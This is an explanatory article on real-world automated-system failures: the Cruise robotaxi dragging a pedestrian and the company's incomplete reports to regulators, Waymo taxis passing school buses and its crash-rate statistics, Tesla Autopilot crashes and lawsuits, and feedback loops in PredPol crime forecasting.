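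The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and was pulling the taxi over. The taxi dragged the woman at up to 7.7 mph until her body caused a wheel to slip. The software treated the slip as a fault in the car's motion and stopped the car. Otherwise the taxi might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

### Why pulling over made things worse

Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, because a car that stays in a traffic lane can cause a second crash or block an ambulance. San Francisco officials had repeatedly complained about Cruise taxis that stopped in traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. Engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the standard that defines the term does not guarantee the lowest possible risk.

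Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car or right beside it, and the taxi could not reliably detect whether anyone was. Its bodywork hid much of the woman from its laser scanners. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the software misjudged where she was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. Her feet and lower legs stayed in view of a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as part of a person.

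Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the taxi could have avoided the dragging by waiting for their confirmation. Under such a rule, a false alarm would block a lane until someone had looked at the video, which is a small drawback compared with the risk of a second serious injury to a pedestrian the taxi has failed to detect.

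The taxi also had enough information to apply the rule. It had tracked a pedestrian for about 36 seconds, lost track of her just after the Nissan hit her, and then braked for an obstacle that it treated as a possible person. As with Uber's car in Tempe, the software failed to use what it had recorded about a pedestrian's movements. Exponent found no hardware or software malfunction, but conceded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without checking.

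Cruise employees called the scenario an "insane hypothetical", and the exact sequence of events was certainly unusual. But Cruise only needed to foresee that a person might be under the car after a collision, however they got there.

### What Cruise told regulators

The remote assistants had seen and heard the crash almost live, but Cruise's incident team first logged it as a minor collision. At 3:45 the next morning, a message in the company's crisis channel made clear that the taxi had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 people at Cruise, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, knew this before the company met regulators and journalists that day.

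Cruise showed city officials the full video and discussed the dragging with them. It did not raise the dragging with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, or with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Quinn Emanuel partly blamed a bad internet connection for what the DMV did not see, but did not interview anyone from the DMV. Journalists saw a video that ended at the moment of impact.

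Two written reports that Cruise had to file with NHTSA also left out the dragging. A paralegal drafted and filed them with little oversight, but two more senior employees, Cruise's deputy general counsel and its communications director, had approved a draft account that omitted the dragging.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise said the omission was part of the reason. On November 2 the company sent NHTSA a report that mentioned the dragging, and recalled 950 vehicles. Vogt resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff (Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024)).

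In 2024, the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, fined Cruise $112,500, and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million. In November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000, and the prosecutors deferred the criminal charge for three years on the condition that the company cooperate and improve its compliance.

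GM stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition. The crash was therefore not the only reason for the closure, though it had led to Cruise losing its permit in its most important market. Koopman considers the lack of disclosure, more than the crash itself, the main reason Cruise had to suspend its service.

### Waymo and the school buses

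In Texas, as in other states, drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's taxis could do this, but they also had a feature to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its taxis predicted other road users' behaviour. A taxi that had correctly stopped for a school bus could now calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on.

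Waymo explained this in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The feature already existed but began to cause this behaviour only when Waymo changed the predictions the feature used, so testing each part separately could easily have missed the problem.

The first known school bus violation by a Waymo taxi was on September 22, 2025, in Austin, Texas, when a taxi stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA opened an inquiry in October, after a video from Atlanta showed a taxi driving around a stopped bus. The agency thought other cases were likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

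Waymo installed a software fix in all affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, and in December it formally recalled 3,067 of them. The recall required no garage visits because the fix was already installed. The company knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

The violations continued. Austin's school district had documented 19 by the time it asked Waymo to stay off the roads at pick-up and drop-off times, and 23 by late January 2026, according to Education Week (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six.

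At least one of the later cases had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, a taxi in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo's fix could not have prevented this, because the mistake was the assistant's. The case also shows a limit of the safeguard that Cruise lacked, since a taxi that waits for a human answer still depends on that answer being right.

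On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later violations. The agency says most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix on November 17, 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA is keeping the total confidential. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

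The fix could have helped considerably even if most of the violations came after it, because Waymo's taxis drove far more miles afterward. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, or roughly 18 million miles at two million miles a week. In the first half of 2026 alone, the taxis drove about 100 million miles. Suppose there were 10 violations before the fix and 20 in those six months. Two-thirds of the violations would have come after the fix, but the rate would have fallen from 0.56 to 0.2 per million miles. The fix would still have been incomplete, since the law requires every driver to stop.

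NHTSA has closed its original inquiry in favour of the query, which could lead to another recall. The NTSB is still investigating. Both agencies are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Other Waymo recalls in 2026 concerned taxis that could drive onto flooded roads or into closed construction zones on freeways.

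### Crashes per mile

A growing list of Waymo's failures may only reflect growing use, as with the chatbot records in the AI Incident Database. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, more than a third of them in the previous six months.

The best independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. Companies had to report even tiny bumps involving driverless cars, while human drivers often don't report theirs. To make the records comparable, the researchers read the companies' description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. Only 22% of crashes met or might have met that standard.

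From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's taxis had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the average human rate, drivers would have two or three crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would change the result substantially.

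The study's weakness is its reliance on descriptions written by the companies. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model read the same kind of descriptions. Of the 512 crashes for which the company had named a police agency elsewhere on the form, the model classified 240 as not worth reporting to police, nearly always because the description didn't mention the police. Teoh and colleagues avoided part of this problem by counting every crash in which an airbag went off. Even if they missed half of the relevant crashes, Waymo's rate would be 2.56 per million miles, still 37% below the human rate.

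Waymo's own comparison covers more miles and focuses on injuries. Waymo reports that its taxis had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of about 58). Waymo adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

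A more serious complication is that many of the taxis that crash are empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Jang found that nobody was inside the taxi in 52% of driverless crashes. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of those with automated cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. When Jang counted only occupied automated cars, the figure rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about two-fifths of the gap. Waymo's injury figures therefore probably overstate the benefit to passengers. Empty cars don't distort the figures for pedestrians, and Waymo reports 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, against about 93 expected from human drivers.

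Insurance claims provide evidence that doesn't rely on the companies' descriptions or police records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%, against human drivers in recent cars with modern safety features, so Waymo's advantage is unlikely to come only from other people driving older cars. Waymo worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re on this research, so it is not fully independent.

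Critics cited by Quartz (2026) object that the taxis drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The IIHS and Waymo comparisons also exclude freeways. Deaths are still too rare to compare confidently, since American drivers cover roughly 80 million miles per death. Past safety records are also an imperfect guide to how the current software drives. The IIHS data, for example, end in 2024, before the update that sent taxis past school buses.

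These comparisons are possible only because Waymo, unlike most of its competitors, publishes its mileage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) estimated an incident rate without company-level figures by dividing self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database by all the autonomous miles that companies reported in California. The number of incidents barely changed over time, while the rate per mile appeared to fall, but neither trend was statistically significant. The incidents came from several jurisdictions but the miles came only from California, so the average of 1.67 incidents per million miles is not a reliable measure of risk.

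After the IIHS study came out, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, said people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video" (Smart Cities Dive). That is good advice for deciding whether the taxis are safer than human drivers overall, but NHTSA's school-bus inquiry began with a video. Crash statistics could not have prompted it, because none of the taxis that passed a bus had hit anyone.

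Mileage alone is also the wrong measure for that fault, because the taxis drove most of their miles nowhere near a stopped school bus. Waymo's 12 citations came over about seven weeks and some 14 million miles, or less than one per million miles. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses the taxis met, the share they passed, and the same share for human drivers. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the company's filing does not include the figures.

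## Tesla Autopilot crashes and the courts

Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must supervise it at all times. This makes it driver assistance, unlike the driverless taxis from Cruise and Waymo. Since 2016, people have died in crashes where neither Autopilot nor the driver reacted to an obstacle. A federal investigation reviewed 956 crashes, and Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a woman's death, and the company owes $243 million unless its appeal succeeds.

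### How Autopilot drives and checks the driver

Autopilot combines two functions. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds the speed the driver sets and slows down behind slower vehicles. Autosteer keeps the car in its lane where it can detect lane markings. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes the 2016 version. The owner's manual for that version told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, which have entry and exit ramps and no stop signs, driveways or crossing traffic.

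The software did not enforce that instruction. It used map data to distinguish types of road, but only to limit the car's speed, and on some highways with side roads it allowed up to 90 mph.

The software measured torque, or turning force, on the steering wheel to check that the driver was paying attention. The weight of a hand was enough to pass this check. If the software detected no hands for long enough, it displayed a message, then sounded a chime, then a louder one. If the driver still did not respond, it displayed a final message and stopped the car in its lane. Above 45 mph, the first message appeared after one to five minutes. At lower speeds, it appeared only on some curves. Touching the wheel restarted the sequence.

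Steering-wheel torque is a poor measure of attention, because a driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone. Some owners avoided the warnings by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

### The truck near Williston

On May 7, 2016, a 40-year-old man was driving a Model S on a four-lane highway near Williston, Florida. Autopilot was on, and the car was going 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. A truck coming the other way turned left across his lanes towards a side road. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed him.

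The road was straight and the weather was clear. The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. The Tesla driver neither braked nor steered, and his last recorded action was to raise the cruising speed almost two minutes before the crash.

Autopilot did not brake because Tesla had designed its collision avoidance for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for vehicles crossing its path. Federal regulators asked a dozen manufacturers about their emergency braking, and none had designed it for crossing traffic either. Drivers could avoid this kind of hazard by following the manual's advice about roads.

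Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven messages and sounded six chimes, but the driver always touched the wheel before the second, louder chime, so he met the software's requirements for the whole trip.

Two agencies investigated and came to different conclusions. NHTSA closed its inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect, because the systems had performed as designed. That September, the NTSB named two probable causes: the truck driver's failure to give way, and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver stop paying attention for long periods and use the system on unsuitable roads. The conclusions are compatible, since a system can work as designed and still make it easy for drivers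 to stop watching the road.

People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, as Uber's inattentive operator in Tempe also showed. How dangerous this is depends on the type of road. Suppose a driver looks away 20% of the time, and a hazard that Autopilot can't handle comes up once every 10,000 miles on freeways and once every 500 miles on other roads. The driver would be looking away for one such hazard every 50,000 miles on freeways and every 2,500 miles on other roads.

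The NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers restrict their driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to measure drivers' attention. Cadillac was already introducing a camera that tracked the driver's head. In September 2016, Tesla had shortened the delay before the first warning to two or three minutes at highway speeds. Drivers who ignored repeated warnings also lost Autosteer for an hour or until they restarted the car. But Autopilot still worked on any road with adequate lane markings.

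### The parked car in Key Largo

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home from work on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone while trying to book a flight and bent down to pick it up. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe at about 60 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student standing next to the Tahoe, and severely injured Dillon Angulo, who was on a date with her.

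McGee had also been pressing the accelerator. According to CleanTechnica (2025), this raised the car's speed to 62 mph and overrode the cruise control, which was set to 45. He said the car gave him no warning before the crash.

According to Marquette University Law School, Autopilot had locked McGee out for inattention 23 times in the three months he had owned the car, including once on that drive. Each time, he could turn it back on by shifting into park and then back into drive.

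Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla. Quimbee, a legal reference site, lists three alleged design defects: drivers could immediately cancel a lockout, they could use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and Autopilot failed to warn McGee or brake when it detected obstacles. Tesla replied that McGee had caused the crash by speeding, overriding the system and looking for his phone, and that no crash-avoidance technology available in 2019 could have prevented it (Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025)).

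Tesla's best argument against the claim about braking is that McGee was pressing the accelerator. That is less relevant to the claims about lockouts and unsuitable roads, which are that Autopilot should not have been available there at all. One of the plaintiffs' experts said a longer lockout would have prevented the crash, but Tesla called this speculative. McGee might have reached for his phone anyway, but a driver who knows the car won't steer itself has a strong reason not to.

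In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom sent a jury the design claims and a claim that Tesla had not adequately warned drivers. She dismissed claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation. Stempel (2025) reports that she did not assume McGee alone was responsible, partly because he testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. In August the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett.

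### What 956 crashes showed

NHTSA opened a second investigation in August 2021, after Teslas hit emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes from 2018 to August 2023 in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use, whether or not it caused the crash. Investigators excluded 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on or was unrelated to the crash, or the evidence was unclear.

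In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these were fatal. In 109 of them, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

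Investigators were also able to check what the driver did in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

These figures show that Tesla's check was inadequate, since the drivers had met its requirements and still missed hazards that were in view for several seconds. They can't measure how often Autopilot users look away, because attentive drivers mostly avoid such crashes and so aren't in the sample.

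Another 111 crashes happened after drivers apparently turned off Autosteer by accident. Turning the wheel hard enough switched off Autosteer but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. Of the 55 crashes that investigators studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after Autosteer switched off.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with few limits on use. In the other systems it tested, a driver could correct the steering and the assistance would resume on its own. Autopilot resisted such corrections and then switched Autosteer off, which could discourage drivers from steering. The agency criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting the driver is not in control, whereas competitors generally used words such as "assist".

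### The recall and the inquiry into it

In December 2023, Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot, acknowledging that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that, according to Teslarati, adds checks for drivers who use Autosteer away from limited-access highways or approach traffic controls, and suspends drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. The NTSB had recommended six years earlier that Tesla prevent the use of Autopilot on unsuitable roads, but Tesla chose to supervise it more closely instead.

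NHTSA closed its investigation on April 25, 2024, and opened a new one the same day to find out whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars and concerns from the agency's preliminary tests. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

Twenty crashes in about four months is a lower rate than in the year to August 2023, when the agency classified 216 crashes under the same three main categories, or about 18 a month. But the two figures are not a reliable measure of improvement, because reports can arrive late and owners did not all install the update at once.

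By January 2026, 98.8% of the 2,031,220 recalled cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure does not measure whether drivers pay more attention after the update. NHTSA does not appear to have announced the result of its inquiry.

### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla argues that it tells drivers to supervise Autopilot and that crashes happen when they don't. In a 2023 post quoted by Michigan Public, the company said that its data "strongly indicates" customers are "far safer" when they can decide where to use Autopilot. It also said that Autopilot improves safety on all types of road when used properly. One objection is that a driver's choice also affects people like Benavides Leon, who had no say in it.

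Tesla publishes crash rates for driving with and without Autopilot, typically as miles driven per crash serious enough to set off an airbag or a similar device. Comparing the two rates can be misleading because drivers use Autopilot more on some roads than on others.

Suppose Autopilot makes no difference to safety, and Teslas crash once every 4 million miles on freeways and once every million miles on other roads. If 90% of Autopilot miles are on freeways, cars using Autopilot will crash once every 3.1 million miles. If only 30% of manual miles are on freeways, manually driven cars will crash once every 1.3 million. Autopilot would look more than twice as safe only because more of its miles are on freeways.

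Drivers can cause a similar distortion even on the same road by turning Autopilot off in heavy rain or confusing roadworks, so that the harder miles count as manual driving. Comparing Teslas with all American cars would add other differences, such as the ages of the cars and their drivers. A fair test would compare crashes on the same kinds of road, in similar conditions and with similar cars and drivers.

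Tesla also does not know about every crash. NHTSA found that the company receives crash data only if the car has a mobile connection and an undamaged antenna, and then mostly for crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. Airbags go off in 18% of the crashes that American police record. Comparing Tesla's rate with a national rate for all police-reported crashes would therefore make the average driver look more than five times worse than a like-for-like comparison would. The missing data may matter less when comparing Teslas with and without Autopilot, because it affects both groups.

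The federal investigation did not establish a crash rate either, so it remains unclear whether Autopilot causes more crashes than it prevents. NHTSA's finding of a defect did not depend on the answer, because Autopilot could prevent many rear-end collisions and still lead to deaths that a better check on drivers would have prevented.

### The verdict on appeal

The Key Largo jury set compensation at $129 million. Tesla owes a third of that, about $43 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company and deter others. Tesla had refused an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial (Fortune, 2025).

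In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla took the case to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, told that court in July that the verdict would wrongly force carmakers to adopt features that are not industry standard. Electrek reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million. The appeal was still pending in August.

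Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury mostly blamed the driver. But punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved, not on its share of responsibility for causing the injuries. Before the trial, Judge Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla "acted in reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and maximise profit.

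### Settlements and the name "Autopilot"

Tesla has settled other cases before a jury could decide them. One was over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez in California in February 2023. His Model S was traveling at about 70 mph with Autopilot on when it hit a fire truck blocking a lane. Tesla settled in September 2026 on confidential terms, according to the Chinese-language report *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (凤凰网, 2026). In June, it had also settled a case over a pedestrian's death involving Full Self-Driving, its more advanced system that also requires supervision.

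The California plaintiffs had accused Tesla of misleading buyers as well as selling a defective product. In May 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria let their misrepresentation claim proceed. 凤凰网 reports that he considered the name "Autopilot" misleading and ruled that the plaintiffs could sue over public statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. The outlet also says the ruling pushed Tesla to settle, which is plausible but can't be confirmed because the settlement terms are confidential.

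Tesla's marketing had long contradicted its manual. In a 2016 video of a car driving with Autopilot on, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". It later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage. In April 2026, Musk acknowledged that millions of Teslas built between early 2019 and early 2023 lacked the hardware to drive without supervision, although many customers had paid thousands of dollars for that ability (Bloomberg Law's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026)).

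Buyers are suing Tesla in a class action over its self-driving promises. The company has asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to stop them from suing as a group, arguing that there is no proof that they all saw the disputed statement on its website (Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*).

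## PredPol and the forecasting of crime by place

PredPol was software that police used to decide where to patrol. For each shift, it listed the 500-by-500-foot areas of a city where it predicted the most crime. This is a form of *predictive policing*, the use of data to forecast where crime will occur or, in other systems, who will be involved in it. Simulations suggest that such software can keep sending officers to neighbourhoods that police already watch closely, even if those places have no more crime than others. Evidence from real use is mixed. In Plainfield, New Jersey, fewer than 100 of 23,631 forecasts matched a reported crime, while a trial in Los Angeles, run partly by the company's founders, linked the software to a 7.4% drop in crime. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023.

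### How the software ranked boxes

The anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham and the mathematician George Mohler co-founded PredPol in 2012. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, describe the method, which comes from the study of earthquakes. An earthquake makes aftershocks nearby more likely for a while. Similarly, a burglary makes another one nearby more likely, for example because the burglar returns to a street that proved easy. The software used only the type, place and time of past crimes. For each box, it calculated

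λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

Here λ(*t*) is the expected number of crimes per day at time *t*, and μ is the box's constant background rate. The sum has one term for each past crime in the box, and *t*ᵢ is the time of that crime. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime triggers, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. In Los Angeles, the software re-estimated these numbers every night using the previous 365 days of crime reports.

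Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.01 crimes per day, and both θ and ω are 0.1. There was a burglary in the box yesterday and another ten days ago. Yesterday's adds 0.1 × 0.1 × e^−0.1, or 0.0090, and the older one adds 0.0037. With the background rate, the total is 0.0227, or about one crime every 44 days. That ranks the box above one with a background rate of 0.02 and no recent crime. If nothing happens in either box for another week, the first box's rate falls to 0.0163 and the second ranks higher. Even a box near the top of the list will probably have no crime on any given day.

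In Los Angeles, officers got a map of the top 20 boxes in their division, usually for a 12-hour shift, and visited them when they had time. The list changed slowly. In one division, 97% of the boxes were on the list again the next day, and 62% were on it a month later.

### Crime and recorded crime

*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) cites the observation that the earthquake model behind PredPol works for earthquakes because "you have seismographs everywhere". Police, by contrast, learn of a crime only if someone reports it or an officer discovers it, so PredPol predicted recorded crime as a proxy for crime.

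Patrols can also change the record. If officers spend more time in a box, they may discover more offences there, such as drug possession. Those offences raise the box's predicted rate, which brings more patrols. This is a *feedback loop*, a process in which a model's outputs shape the data it later learns from.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested the idea with drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two mostly non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents,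 although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

That result came from biased records alone. To add feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed the extra crimes back into it. The gap in predicted crime rates between targeted areas and other areas kept widening.

Police had not acted on any of the forecasts in the study, and the 20% was an assumption. The study's estimates of where people use drugs in Oakland may also be wrong, because they relied on national survey data. But HRDAG, the research group that promoted the study, points out in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the feedback result does not depend on those estimates. Even if the records were representative at the start, extra discoveries in targeted areas would make them unrepresentative. The AI Incident Database lists PredPol's biases as Incident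 54 and includes the simulation among the reports on that incident.

### Two districts with equal crime

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with a simple mathematical model. Each day, one officer visits one of two districts, chosen at random. Each district's chance of being chosen equals its share of all recorded crimes. Only crimes the officer finds are added to the record.

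Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime and start with one record each. One possible run, leaving out the days when the officer finds nothing, goes like this:

| Where the officer finds a crime | Records in A and B | Chance that the next visit is to A |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 and 1 | 50% |
| A | 2 and 1 | 67% |
| A | 3 and 1 | 75% |
| B | 3 and 2 | 60% |
| A | 4 and 2 | 67% |
| A | 5 and 2 | 71% |

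A now looks more than twice as dangerous as B, purely by luck. Early luck has a lasting effect because each new record matters less as the total grows. A's share of the visits eventually settles, but with this starting point it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. In half of all runs, one district ends up with more than three-quarters of the visits.

Real police departments start with many more records, so the outcome depends less on luck and more on past patrols. If those patrols had left 60 records in A and 40 in B, A's share would probably settle near 60%. On average, the loop would neither worsen the old imbalance nor correct it.

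Even a slight difference in crime rates makes the loop run away. If an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the model eventually sends every patrol to B. B has only 52% of the crime and should get about that share of the patrols.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a remedy. If police go to a district 90% of the time, the department should randomly discard 90% of the crimes that officers discover there before updating the model. In their simulations, this brought patrols close to the correct shares, even with PredPol's algorithm unchanged.

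### The developers' reply

PredPol argued that its software could not discriminate because it used no data on race, which the company said "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" (quoted in The Markup, 2021). But in a segregated city, an address reveals a lot about race. Impact Pro, the health-risk score, did not use race either, and it still underestimated the needs of Black patients.

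The developers' better argument is that the Oakland study used the wrong kind of crime. PredPol said it did not use drug offences, traffic citations or arrests. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, argue that such software mostly uses crimes that the public reports, such as burglary and robbery. Any feedback would then lead police to places where residents call for help. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research that supports the premise by finding that victims or witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that reach police, and officers on the scene about 6%.

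Ensign and colleagues' formula shows how much reports from the public could help. Suppose that these reports count as much as officers' discoveries, and that residents of both districts report crime in proportion to how much there is. In the example with crime rates of 10% and 11%, B would then get 53.6% of the patrols instead of 100%, close to the correct 52.4%. The error is larger when the districts' crime rates differ more, but accurate public reports still keep one district from getting all the patrols.

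Residents do not report crime equally everywhere. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated six years of crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using a survey of how often people in each of 19 districts were victims of crime and how often they told the police. They trained a model similar to PredPol's only on crimes that victims reported, with no feedback from patrols. Each day the model picked the 50 grid cells, each one kilometre square, where it predicted the most crime.

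In Usaquén, 18% of people had been victims of crime, the highest share of any district, but only 13% of victims told the police, the lowest share. The model predicted just 20% as many hot spots there as there were. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported the crime, it predicted 126% as many as there were. This is the same problem as predicting pothole complaints in place of potholes. Akpinar and colleagues tried dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate. This brought the number of predicted hot spots closer to the true number, but the model often still picked the wrong cells.

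Uneven reporting leads police to neglect districts that under-report crime and over-patrol those that report more, so it does not always hurt the same groups. In a 2012 American government report that The Markup cites, Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report crimes than white and richer victims. That could send more patrols to their neighbourhoods even if officers were unbiased.

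### What happened in the boxes

The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analysed more than 5.9 million forecasts that PredPol had left on an unsecured server. Across 38 jurisdictions, the software disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Neighbourhoods with few forecasts tended to be whiter and richer, and many went years without one. The data show where the software sent police, but not whether those places had more crime, because the only local measure of crime is usually the police record.

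Brantingham and colleagues studied arrests during the Los Angeles trial, in which officers used maps drawn up by either PredPol's algorithm or a human analyst. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of map. The areas marked by the algorithm had roughly twice as many arrests as those marked by analysts, but also roughly twice as much crime, and total arrests in each police division did not rise. This is evidence that the algorithm was no more biased than the analysts. The comparison cannot establish that either was fair, and it leaves out people whom officers stopped but did not arrest.

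*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) gives the best evidence on feedback in real use. In November 2019, a large American jurisdiction, unnamed in the paper, added burglary to the crimes that PredPol used to choose boxes. Officers got the new list, but the software kept producing the old one in the background. This let Jabri compare boxes that officers were told to patrol with similar boxes that they never saw.

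Serious property and violent crime was nearly 30% lower in the boxes officers saw, a drop of about 3 crimes per 1,000 boxes. For these crimes, the loop would work in reverse, because patrols would reduce crime and lower the box's predicted rate until the software selected other boxes. But calls about gunshots rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, possibly because people were more willing to report shots with police nearby or because officers heard the shots themselves. The software also used those calls as an input, so patrols could lead to more patrols where gunshots were reported.

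Jabri also found wider racial disparities in arrests. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell in the patrolled boxes, but arrests of Black people did not fall in proportion. Weaker evidence suggested that traffic arrests of Black people rose. The jurisdiction did not record where its patrol cars went, so the study measures the effect of telling officers to visit a box, whether or not they did.

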